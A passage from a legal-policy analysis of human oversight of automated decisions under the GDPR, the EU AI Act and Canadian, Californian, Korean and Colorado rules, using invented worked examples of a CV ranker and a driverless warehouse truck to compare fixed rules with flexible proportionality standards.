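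The judgment also limited the software. According to IEU Monitoring's summary, police units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. An official cannot check a match against clear criteria if the software's criteria have changed without the official knowing.

This ruling concerned police data and fundamental rights, where courts are especially strict, and it rested on the passenger data directive rather than Article 22. A company that sells recruitment software does not have to follow the ruling. Even so, review criteria take little effort to write down, and an employer without them will struggle to explain why a recruiter agreed with a ranking.

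### What an authority wants to see

Before these judgments, EU data protection authorities had adopted guidelines under which review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision and had to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority has since developed this into more practical guidance. The first version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on court decisions, research, existing guidelines and the experience of the authority's staff. It also referred to Article 14 of the AI Act to help interpret human involvement.

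The draft had chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. The authority published the final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final guidance has four corresponding pillars and requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), gives the assessment of online job applications as an example of algorithmic decision-making.

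A recruiter who sees only the ranker's input data will struggle to meet that requirement. If a candidate spent three years caring for a parent and the ranker classified this as unexplained unemployment, the recruiter needs to read the covering letter to notice the mistake.

The table sets out the questions raised by the rulings and the guidance. The records in the last column are suggestions based on them, not an official list.

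| Question about the reviewer | Where it arises | A record that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can she change the outcome? | BDK Advokati on the Uber case | A written mandate, and system permissions that match it |
| Does the review ever make a difference? | The Uber judgment | Number of changed outcomes, with an estimate of the system's error rate |
| Does the score settle nearly every case? | *SCHUFA* | Outcomes at each level of the score |
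| What does she check? | *Ligue des droits humains* | Review criteria, and the criterion applied in each case |
| Does she look beyond the algorithm's data? | The Dutch guidance | Documents she opened, and short reasons |

People can fake such records or fill them in without thinking. A reviewer can choose the same criterion from a menu 380 times in a row, and a manager who hears that changed outcomes look good can set a quota for changes. Time stamps and spot checks can help here too.

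The Dutch authority also wants organisations to check their own systems without waiting for a complaint. In a letter of 8 August 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*), it urged the Dutch tax administration to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against Article 22 and other rules.

### Taking part and being able to oversee

The Dutch authority was right to read Article 22 of the GDPR alongside Article 14 of the AI Act, but Article 22 depends on whether a person really took part in a particular decision, while Article 14 depends on whether the provider designed the system so that people can oversee it effectively. An authority can assess that design before anyone has used the system.

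Complying with one provision therefore doesn't guarantee compliance with the other. Software that sets pay rises may well meet Article 14 if its overseer watches the totals and can correct individual rises. But Article 22 may still apply, because no person takes part in the ordinary pay decision. Conversely, if a recruiter reads all 400 CVs and decides before she opens the ranking, she has clearly taken part, so Article 22 doesn't prohibit the decision. The provider could still breach Article 14 if its software gave her no information about its weaknesses and no way to correct a ranking.

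The evidence can also be split between companies. Uber ran both the software and the Kraków office, so it could have supplied all the evidence the court wanted. The maker of a CV ranker doesn't know how long its customers' recruiters spend on each candidate. The maker can be expected to supply the override, the logs and a display that includes the covering letter, but the employer has to show that its recruiters use them.

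Article 22 also lacks a qualifier like "as appropriate and proportionate". A decision is either solely automated or it isn't, and a company cannot argue that real participation would be disproportionate for a cheap product. The Uber and *SCHUFA* rulings therefore help to decide whether oversight is "effective" under the first paragraph of Article 14, but they offer little guidance on how far the five abilities in the fourth paragraph must go. The Bulgarian tax case is a better guide to that question, because there the CJEU lets a company choose its measures and then requires a judge to check whether they suit the risk.

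### Plans to change Article 22

Article 22 has not changed so far. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend it through a "Digital Omnibus" on data law, which is separate from the regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026. The Commission's version replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. It also allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

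The member states rejected the first change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, an explanatory note of April 2026, kept the prohibition with its limited exemptions and dealt with contracts in a recital. Under the recital in the May draft, a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a person could also take it. But if several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. The April note also proposed that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, write guidelines on security measures under Article 32. These guidelines could do for "appropriate" security roughly what the AI standards are meant to do for oversight.

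The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). MLex reported in June that a draft report from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the existing safeguards on automated decisions (*Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). That could still change, since the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy (*Ranking*, 2026).

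The point about contracts could matter a good deal in recruitment. The authorities' existing guidelines accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, because people could not practically read them all. An employer with 400 applications can't easily make that argument now. If the recital becomes law, the employer could argue that automatic rejection is necessary for entering into an employment contract, even though a recruiter could have read every CV in a few days. A rejected candidate would then have to ask for a human review herself, and she would first need to know that software had rejected her.

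## What the regimes share, applied to two AI systems

An employer that is legally allowed to automate rejections still needs software that people can oversee. How far that oversight must go depends on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14. The table compares this phrase with wording that courts and regulators have applied for longer.

| Law and its words | What counts | Does cost count? | Who must prove what | Good practice and standards | Who has the last word |
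|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace safety: "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Risk against money, time and trouble | Yes, but only a gross disproportion excuses a company | The prosecutor proves a real risk, the company that it did enough | Recognised good practice usually settles the matter | Criminal courts |
| EU machinery: "as far as possible" | The hazard and the state of the art | Not directly | The manufacturer, unless it follows a cited standard | A cited standard brings a presumption of conformity | Authorities, then courts |
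| EU medical devices: "as far as possible" | Risk against benefit to patients | No | The manufacturer, unless it follows a cited standard | A cited standard brings a presumption of conformity | Authorities, then courts |
| US consumer products: "reasonably necessary" | Injuries prevented against price and usefulness | Yes, on equal terms | The agency, with substantial evidence | The agency writes a fixed rule | Federal courts |
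| US limits on toxic substances at work: "to the extent feasible" | Workers' health, up to what an industry can achieve | Only if the industry as a whole could not bear it | The agency | The agency writes a fixed limit | Federal courts |
| US data security: a ban on "unfair" practices | Likely injury against the cost of stronger security | Yes | The regulator | Past settlements offer guidance | Federal courts |
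| GDPR security: "appropriate to the risk" | Risk to people, then state of the art, cost and context | Yes, as one factor, with no set ratio | The organisation that controls the data | An approved code is one element of proof | National courts, guided by the CJEU |
| AI Act, Article 14(4): "as appropriate and proportionate" | Risk, autonomy and context | No mention of it; at most a modest role | The provider, unless it follows a cited standard | The oversight standard is still a draft | Authorities, then courts |

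In every row of the table, someone other than the company makes the final decision. None of these laws requires a safeguard that would not reduce the risk. A company can rarely use its limited funds as an excuse, although American data security orders have tied safeguards to a company's size.

The laws differ most in how they treat cost. Suppose a safeguard costs €200 per product and prevents €100 of expected harm (both figures are invented). The American test for consumer products would not require it. British law would, if the risk were serious enough for a disproportion factor of 3. A medical device manufacturer would have to fit it unless it left patients worse off, and a machinery manufacturer would have to if the state of the art included it. A judge applying the GDPR could decide either way.

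Who bears the burden of proof mostly depends on who sets the details of the duty. American agencies that write a fixed rule for a whole industry have to justify it. Where the law leaves the details to the company, the company usually has to justify its choice, with American data security as the exception. This matters for AI because good figures are scarce. If nobody knows how many bad rankings recruiters catch, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. Under Article 14, the provider bears that burden until it can follow a cited standard.

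### The British test and the high-risk tier

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) maps the AI Act onto the British approach, which sorts risks into three bands. Prohibited AI systems correspond to intolerable risks, and minimal-risk systems to broadly acceptable ones. High-risk systems fall into the middle band, where providers must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits". If that is right, the maker of a CV ranker can draw on more than seventy years of British case law.

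However, the Act contains no such phrase, and Teichmann's footnote for the claim cites an article on acceptable levels of investment risk. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which appears in the Act's rules on systems that keep learning after sale, as equivalent to the British standard. The European Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices in 2010.

Other passages that Teichmann quotes give the comparison more support. Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the Act's requirements, and recital 64 refers to measures that are "proportionate and effective", so the legislators evidently expected some trade-offs. But neither passage mentions cost or how far it must exceed the benefit.

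In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) also favoured the British test, but as a proposal to the legislators. The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9 required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and left out the limit that medical device law attaches to those words. They called this unworkable, because a developer can always add one more measure. They also found a consultant advising device companies to put any thoughts about economics in a separate document. Companies that do this are hard to trust, because they obey a strict rule on paper and evade it in practice.

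Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's draft, under which the remaining risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". In negligence law, reasonableness covers the three terms of the Hand formula and how much a precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Parliament's draft also required providers to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible", a phrase they thought the draft's references to reasonableness needed to soften. They suggested the British test as a possible compromise, since it already favours safety over cost and is practicable without other provisions.

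The negotiators did not adopt it. They kept "as far as technically feasible" but dropped "reasonably" before "judged". In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, "reasonably" still appears in Article 9(3), which limits risk management to risks that a provider may reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The Act therefore contains Parliament's strict phrase but only part of the wording meant to make it workable.

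Read literally, Article 9 would oblige a software company to build a €400,000 display simply because programmers know how to build one. Authorities are unlikely to insist on every feasible measure, since the list has no end. But a provider that leaves out a feasible measure will do better to rely on "reasonably" in Article 9(3), "proportionate" in Article 14(4) and recognised good practice than on a British multiplier. The British test is still useful as a minimum check. If an omission would fail that test because the measure's cost is not grossly disproportionate, the provider should expect trouble under the AI Act too, though passing the test would not make the omission safe under the Act.

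### Weighing rights against money

The British calculation requires a monetary value for the harm. The regulator has one for preventing a death, but nobody has published one for a fair chance at a job. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026), the Commission's impact assessment for the Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Some legal scholars go further and think that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction in terms.

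Gasiola and colleagues argue that interests can be weighed without putting a price on them. A court that lets data protection prevail over a company's freedom to do business has ranked the two interests, and a series of such decisions shows roughly how much weight each carries. Courts do sometimes award money, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent to a third country. But that sum was compensation, and paying it in advance would not have made the transfer lawful.

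According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), an assessor under the Act asks how seriously a system could interfere with a right before asking how likely this is. If the interference reaches the core of the right, no purpose outweighs it. If the interference is less serious, the assessor can consider both the system's benefits and the costs of regulation. The paper also describes a balancing test, which weighs an application's benefits against its possible harms in concrete scenarios instead of by category of use.

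This account works best as an explanation of how the legislators sorted AI systems into tiers. Letting each provider weigh its own costs against other people's rights goes further, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whatever measure of risk gives a convenient answer. Suppose a ranker places 1% of 10,000 applicants a year far too low. Its provider could truthfully report that each applicant faces a 1 in 100 chance of a bad ranking, that about 100 people a year lose out, or that at least one serious error every year is practically certain. A provider that collected no data on errors could even report an estimate of zero. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations.

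What oversight requires depends largely on whether the errors are random. If they are, comparing the price of a better display with the number of errors it would catch is crude but defensible. That comparison is not enough when the errors fall mainly on one group, because cost alone does not justify discrimination in EU law. Teichmann likewise expects systematic discrimination to count as an unacceptable residual risk.

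### A CV ranker with 10,000 applications a year

The figures in this example are invented. An employer fills 25 posts a year and receives 400 applications for each, or 10,000 in total. The ranker puts 20 people on each shortlist, so a recruiter reads 500 applications in any case. A careful review takes six minutes, including reading the covering letter and noting reasons. One recruiter can spend 1,000 hours a year on reviews, at €40 an hour.

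The ranker wrongly rejects 100 people who belonged on a shortlist. Sixty of them are borderline cases in places 21 to 60, and the other 40 are scattered further down. The recruiter notices 70% of the errors in the applications she reads. She could read every application, or only the shortlists, the 1,000 borderline cases and a random tenth of the remaining 8,500.

| | Every application | Shortlists, borderline cases and a sample |
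|---|---|---|
| Applications read | 10,000 | 2,350 |
| Hours a year | 1,000 | 235 |
| Recruiters needed | 1 | About a quarter of one |
| Cost a year | €40,000 | €9,400 |
| Wrongful rejections caught, out of 100 | 70 | About 45 |
| Applicants whom nobody considers | 0 | 7,650 |

Full review is clearly possible here, since one recruiter could do it in 1,000 hours. If the employer gives her only 40 hours, she has about 14 seconds per application.

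Full review takes an extra 765 hours and catches 25 more errors, at roughly €1,200 each. If preventing a wrongly refused interview is worth €300, a British disproportion factor of 3 would justify spending only €900 per error, so the employer could leave out full review. A factor of 10 would justify spending €3,000, so the employer could not leave it out. Nobody has settled the value or the factor, so the employer cannot tell from this calculation whether it may leave out full review.

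The assumption that a reviewer notices 70% of errors is also doubtful. Somebody who reads 10,000 CVs a year will get bored, and if she notices fewer than 45% of the errors, full review catches fewer errors than the cheaper design does with a reviewer who notices 70%.

Teichmann suggests that a CV-screening tool might need only simpler oversight, such as periodic audits and an option to override. In this example, an audit of a random tenth of the rejections would catch about seven of the 100 errors. Reading the borderline cases catches 42, so the recruiter should spend most of her time on those. Adding the random sample catches only about three more, but it can reveal a fault in the software. If an update makes the software misread two-column CVs, and errors in the lower ranks rise from 40 to 400, she will find about 28 instead of three and know to stop relying on the ranking.

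The cheaper design has a legal weakness because no person considers 7,650 of the applicants. AESIA would usually want a person to check these rejections before they take effect, and the employer may lack a lawful basis under the GDPR for automating them.

Of the five abilities, interpreting the output, overriding it and resisting automation bias matter most. Monitoring relies mainly on a random sample. The stop function can be modest if rejections wait until the next working day. The provider must supply the queue of borderline cases, a way to draw the random sample, and an override that works for one candidate or a whole batch.

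It can also make the ranking easier to interpret with little extra work. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* divides screening into stages. In the first, *parsing*, software extracts facts from the CV, and later stages use those facts to score and rank candidates. A recruiter who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the software scored the candidate harshly or missed the candidate's last job because of the page layout. If the screen shows the extracted facts beside the original CV, the recruiter can spot the missing job in seconds.

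A provider probably cannot justify leaving out the borderline queue as "too costly", since the queue takes some programming and catches most of the errors. The excuse that customers did not ask for it should also fail, because the customers are employers and the people at risk are applicants, who have no say in what the employer buys. The provider also cannot blame a supplier that keeps its language model secret, because the provider built the recruitment system on that model and remains responsible for the system's compliance.

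Arguments about effect are more likely to succeed. The provider might leave out a warning before every decision if a trial showed that recruiters dismissed it and caught no more errors. It might decline to build tools for reviewing all 10,000 applications if recruiters who used them caught no more errors than those who read the borderline cases and the sample. Both arguments need evidence from a trial, because without it the provider would only be guessing, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

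### A driverless truck among people

These figures are invented too. A warehouse runs 20 driverless trucks for 16 hours a day, and each makes ten steering decisions a second. That is 11.5 million decisions a day. Reviewing each one for a second would take 3,200 hours, or 400 people working eight-hour shifts, and every review would come too late to change the steering.

Suppose a truck is travelling at 2 metres per second when a worker steps out 3 metres ahead of it. Its stopping distance, d, depends on its speed, v, the delay before it brakes, t, and its deceleration, a:

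d = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

The truck's sensors trigger the brakes after 0.1 seconds, and it slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, because harder braking could throw the load off. It stops after about 1.5 metres. A remote supervisor needs 2.2 seconds to notice the worker, decide and press a button, which increases the stopping distance to 5.7 metres. The truck would hit the worker before the supervisor pressed the button. Slowing to 1 metre per second at blind corners cuts the automatic stopping distance to less than half a metre.

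The worker's safety therefore depends on the sensors, the speed limit at corners and a safe way of braking. The supervisor is useful for problems that develop over minutes or weeks. She can stop a truck that is heading for spilled oil, or notice that one truck has started to make eight emergency stops per 100 kilometres while the others make two. Of the five abilities, stopping safely and monitoring thus matter most, and a power to override single steering decisions would add almost nothing.

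The truck's manufacturer is subject to machinery law rather than directly to Article 14. The existing machinery rules, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026), require manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene and to make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe. Machinery law thus treats a frequent need for intervention as a design fault, while the AI Act treats a person's power to intervene as protection. A well-designed truck satisfies both, because its supervisor can always stop it but seldom has to.

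Machinery law also forbids giving operators so much information that it overloads them. Suppose each truck sends six alerts an hour and each alert takes 45 seconds to deal with. The 20 trucks then produce 90 minutes of work every hour. If the manufacturer sends only the most serious of every six alerts, the supervisor has 15 minutes of work an hour. Sending fewer alerts improves oversight here, provided the manufacturer has tested which alerts matter. The rules also require a sound or light signal where a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, so workers near the truck do not depend on the supervisor to warn them.

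If the manufacturer left out a backup radio for the remote stop to save €600 per truck, it probably could not defend the choice on cost, because the test in machinery law is the state of the art, not the price. Arguing that customers did not ask for the radio would fail for the same reason as with the CV ranker, since the manager who buys the truck is not the person standing in the aisle.

The manufacturer could argue instead that the truck brakes by itself half a second after losing the signal, so a second radio would not stop it any sooner. This argument might succeed if the manufacturer has tested the truck with a full load and on a wet floor. It would be less convincing if trucks often lost the signal in front of a fire exit, because somebody would then need the backup radio to move them away. The manufacturer could also leave out live explanations of each steering decision, because nobody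 could read them in time, as long as it kept the data for investigators.

HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, advises in a white paper that companies do a new risk analysis before adding a new type of machine to an existing system. If the analysis finds new or greater hazards for the whole system, the company that runs the system can legally become its manufacturer. A company that mixes trucks from two suppliers in its warehouse may then have to justify the missing radio itself.

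### The record behind an omission

The provider should write down its reasons before the product goes on sale. Annex IV to the AI Act already requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of which oversight measures a system needs. On the scaling reading of Article 14(4), every high-risk system needs all five abilities to some degree, so the provider can justify leaving out a particular measure but not a whole ability. When a measure is left out, the record should first state what still provides the ability. The table gives suggested entries for the two examples.

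| Entry | CV ranker without tools for reviewing every application | Truck without a backup radio |
|---|---|---|
| What supplies the ability instead | Borderline queue, random sample, override before rejections go out | Automatic stop when the signal fails |
| Who could suffer, and how badly | Qualified applicants lose interviews, perhaps more often in some groups | A truck hits a worker or blocks an exit |
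| What the missing measure would add | Errors that recruiters catch with and without it | Stopping distance and time to clear an exit, with and without it |
| What it would cost | Building and running costs for the whole product, minus savings | Parts, fitting and maintenance per truck, minus savings |
| The remaining risk, and why it is acceptable | Errors per applicant, per year and by group | Expected collisions and blocked exits per year |
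| Good practice | The draft oversight standard and comparable rankers | Standards for driverless trucks and comparable models |
| When to reconsider | A new model, or three errors in one quarter's sample | Any injury, or more lost signals than in the tests |

Cost has its own row because providers that hide it invite suspicion and because it matters when two measures work equally well. At least one other row should also contain a number.

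The provider also needs evidence from everyday use, and ordinary logs may not supply it. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a list of actions cannot show whether a person was able to intervene. That depends on whether she had the authority and enough time when the decision was made. The entry "rejection sent, 14:02" would be the same whether the recruiter had a day to object or no chance at all. A better log would also record when the candidate entered the queue, who could hold the letter back, and whether that person's permission was active.

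Janssen claims that a record needs such details, not that they are enough. Somebody can falsify a detailed record, and a recruiter with a full day to object may never look. The report also describes an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but it gives no results yet. The narrow argument about rejections is convincing without them.

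### More autonomous agents

An AI agent's work becomes harder to review as the number of steps grows. Suppose an agent replaces the ranker and takes 12 steps per application, from reading the CV to writing to the candidate. If each step is right 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that an application is processed without error is 0.995¹², or about 94%. About 580 of the 10,000 applications would contain at least one error, compared with 50 for a single step. A recruiter who spent one minute on each of the 120,000 steps would need 2,000 hours, twice as long as reading all the applications herself.

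She could approve every step and still miss a serious problem. Janssen describes a company where one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The company has a problem if information from the documents reaches the desk. In recruitment, one agent might read a candidate's request for wheelchair access to book a suitable room, while another ranks the candidates. Someone reviewing the two steps separately would not see the candidate's disability affecting her rank. The records have to show where the ranking agent's information came from.

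It therefore makes sense to concentrate human review on the steps that are hard to undo, which in this example means mainly the rejection. The agent could prepare one batch of letters for each of the 25 posts, and the recruiter could read the borderline cases and the sample before releasing each batch. The reading would still take 235 hours, but she would also need to check what the agent had done along the way.

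A rejection letter can wait until the morning for human review, though a provider might object that its agent works too fast for that. The warehouse truck also works too fast for human review, but tests can show that its sensors stop it sooner than a supervisor could. If the provider cannot make oversight of the agent effective, it can let the agent do less on its own.

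## Choosing between specific and flexible wording

A provider whose AI recruitment agent sends out rejections overnight has to judge for itself whether holding them until morning is "proportionate". The EU's legislators could instead have written that no AI system may reject a job applicant until a recruiter has had one working day to look at the application. Providers would then know what to build, but the rule would be useless for an AI-driven warehouse truck, and it would delay a hospital that needs a nurse for tonight's shift.

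### When a fixed rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the choice between fixed rules and flexible norms is mainly about when to work out what good conduct would be in a given situation. (Kaplow calls flexible norms "standards", which are unrelated to technical standards.) With a fixed rule, the legislator does this once, before anyone acts. With a flexible norm, each firm has to predict the answer, and a court may have to work it out again afterwards. Fixed rules therefore take more work to write and flexible norms take more work to apply, so a fixed rule is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

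Let W be the cost of writing a norm and A the cost to each provider of applying it. A fixed rule is cheaper overall once the number of providers, n, is large enough:

n > (W fixed − W flexible) ÷ (A flexible − A fixed)

The figures below are invented. The cost of applying the flexible norm includes legal advice, a trial with overseers and a share of later disputes.

| | Fixed rule | Flexible norm |
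|---|---|---|
| Writing it | €3,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Applying it, per provider | €5,000 | €45,000 |
| Total for 400 makers of CV rankers | €5,000,000 | €18,200,000 |
| Total for 6 makers of surgical robots | €3,030,000 | €470,000 |

Specific wording is cheaper than flexible wording when there are more than 70 providers. Flexible wording would make 400 makers of CV rankers each pay separately for much the same answer, but it is cheaper when only six makers of surgical robots have to work out what the duty requires.

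A fixed rule will suit some products badly. Suppose each bad fit costs €100,000 in useless features or missed errors. The fixed rule for CV rankers would still be cheaper than the flexible norm unless it suited more than 132 of the 400 products badly. This calculation assumes that providers who judge for themselves never make mistakes, so it understates the cost of the flexible norm.

The speed of technological change is a common argument for flexible wording, but a weaker one than it seems if legislators update specific rules on time. If they had to rewrite a rule every two years, five versions in ten years would cost €15 million. But under flexible wording, each provider would also have to reconsider what "proportionate" means five times, so the break-even point would rise only from 70 providers to 74. Legislators may not keep to that schedule, though, since the AI Act took more than three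 years from proposal to publication.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A fixed rule can be detailed, with one waiting period for office jobs and another for emergency shifts, while a flexible norm can be crude in practice if courts look at only one factor. Some people who complain that fixed rules are rigid are really objecting to a particular rule's lack of detail.

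### Diver's pilots

Nine years before Kaplow, Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* divided precision into three qualities. A rule is *transparent* if its words have a clear meaning that everyone shares, *accessible* if people can apply it without much effort, and *congruent* if it produces the results its author wanted.

Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of training a replacement. The table gives Diver's three ways of wording this rule, each with an equivalent for recruiters who oversee a CV ranker.

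| Diver's pilot rule | An equivalent for recruiters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after turning 60 | Spend three minutes on every rejected application | Grounds fit pilots; wastes time on hopeless applications |
| Nobody may fly who poses an "unreasonable risk" | Oversee the ranking proportionately | People disagree about what it means |
| Nobody may fly who falls within certain tables of age, experience, blood pressure and so on | Look up the minutes in a table of posts, error rates and applicant numbers | Laborious to apply |

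Combining the versions does not remove the problem. The policymaker could let "reasonably healthy" pilots fly after 60, but that exception is as vague as the second version. Or the policymaker could add a list of factors to "unreasonable risk", such as age, alertness and skill. Diver thinks such lists make a rule only slightly clearer unless they also define each factor and how much it counts.

Diver also suggests that a regulator could test a rule by giving the same cases to a sample of the people who must follow it. The share of answers that match the regulator's would measure congruence, agreement among the respondents would measure transparency, and the time they needed would measure accessibility. Diver considers these measures expensive and imperfect, but the Commission could learn a good deal by giving thirty providers its draft guidance on Article 14 and asking whether a certain ranker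 needs any stop function beyond a window that closes. If they split evenly, the guidance would need more work, and it would be much cheaper to discover this before 400 companies had paid for advice.

### Canada: duties tied to a score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private firms. A department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts its system in one of four levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels the "final decision must be made by a human".

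A department therefore knows its duties as soon as it knows its score, and it also knows which scores to avoid. The third level starts just above 50%. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for measures that reduce risk, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with a raw score of 58% would then fall to the second level, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The deduction may be deserved, but the department answers the questions itself. Publishing the results gives outsiders some chance to notice an implausible answer.

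The operative words also leave a gap by specifying who decides but not how carefully. Under them, an official who signs 380 refusals after spending four seconds on each has still made the final decision in every case.

### California: a definition with cumulative conditions

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without "human involvement". According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires the reviewer to understand the output and how to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently based on that analysis.

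All of the conditions must be met, so a recruiter who has full authority but does not understand the scores does not count as human involvement. A business can check each condition in advance, which is much easier than deciding whether its oversight is "proportionate". The duty to analyse is the weak point, because a business can describe a very quick look as analysis. It has a strong reason to do so because human involvement takes its software outside these rules, much as it takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

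The regulations do not apply to a company with annual revenue below about $28 million unless it handles a lot of personal data or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing that data. Businesses that use automated decisions must normally offer people an opt-out or a human appeal, but not for a hiring tool that only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination. The maker of a CV ranker would probably tell its customers that its product meets these conditions.

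### South Korea: details left to the government

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and screening loans. One duty is to have people manage and supervise the system. The Act leaves the details to a presidential decree and the science ministry.

The statute requires that somebody supervise a company's product but specifies very little about what that person must be able to do. A company could appoint a supervisor who never intervenes and argue that it had complied. The decree and the ministry's guidance can close such gaps, and the government can change them faster than parliament can amend an Act. This approach postpones the work of writing a fixed rule until officials know more about the technology. It also lets a new government change what the duty requires without another vote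 in parliament.

The EU also delegates much of the detail, but to standards bodies whose drafting committees work in private. Korean officials at least answer to an elected government for their choices.

### Colorado: from reasonable care to human review

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, the law imposed a duty of reasonable care on the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. As in negligence law, a firm must act as a careful firm would, but it learns what that required only when somebody challenges its conduct.

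The duty never took effect. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new version drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

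Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a person disadvantaged by an automated decision, such as a rejected job applicant, can now ask for "meaningful human review". The statute defines this review fairly closely. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant available evidence, have enough information to understand the output's limits and main factors, and not "default to the system output". But the wording on when the deployer owes a review is flexible, requiring one only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

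In August 2026 the state's attorney general published draft rules to clarify the phrase. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) list seven factors, including the size and reversibility of the harm, the cost of the review, and the deployer's size and capacity. No factor is decisive, and Diver criticised this kind of list. But the draft gives some guidance on weight, because it presumes that review is commercially reasonable if the decision is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". In every case the deployer bears the burden of proving that review is not commercially reasonable.

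In one of the draft's examples, a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because software has counted rule violations against her. An investigation had cleared her of some of them, but the software had no record of this. Housing is a basic need, so the landlord must review her evidence unless it can show that doing so is impossible or could not change the result. In another example, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit, and stops there. This takes little effort and is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires reviewers to consider the available evidence.

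The examples do not settle how much an employer owes a rejected applicant. Suppose that 9,500 of an employer's 10,000 applicants a year miss the shortlist, and that a review with written reasons takes half an hour at €40 an hour. If 2% of the rejected applicants ask for a review, the reviews cost €3,800 a year, which the employer could hardly call unreasonable. If 40% ask, they cost €76,000. The employer might then cite its limited capacity, and that argument would sound stronger if its software had rejected more applicants.

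A deployer can also try to escape the law by denying that the software "materially influenced" the decision. A revised draft in October presumed such influence whenever the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software for independent reasons. That is true, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which nobody else is likely to have.

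Crenshaw's objection to the rule on human review is weaker. He argues that the statute requires only a trained person with the authority to override, but the statute also requires that person to consider the evidence, have enough information about the output and not simply defer to it. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

### Objections to flexible wording

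Under a flexible norm, a company first decides for itself what its duty requires, and the penalty for deciding wrongly may be too small to make it careful. A software company with a turnover of €5 million faces a maximum fine of €150,000 under the AI Act, while the display for its CV ranker would cost €400,000. Even if an inspector were certain to find a breach, the fine alone would not make the display worth building. A fixed rule would not change these figures, but the company could no longer hope to win a dispute over what its duty requires.

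However, authorities can order a product off the market, which would be far worse than the fine for a company that sells only one product. Once they have found a breach, they can also replace the vague duty with a fixed rule for that company by telling it exactly what to build. *LabMD* is a warning against orders that merely repeat the law.

Small firms suffer more from uncertainty. The €45,000 in the numerical example is less than 1% of a turnover of €5 million but 9% of a turnover of €500,000. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that ambiguities in Colorado's law could discourage innovation and disrupt ordinary business. Official guidance and technical standards can reduce this cost by answering common questions once for everybody. Fixed rules can also be hard on small firms. The AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches is easy to understand, but it requires half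 the staff of a four-person office.

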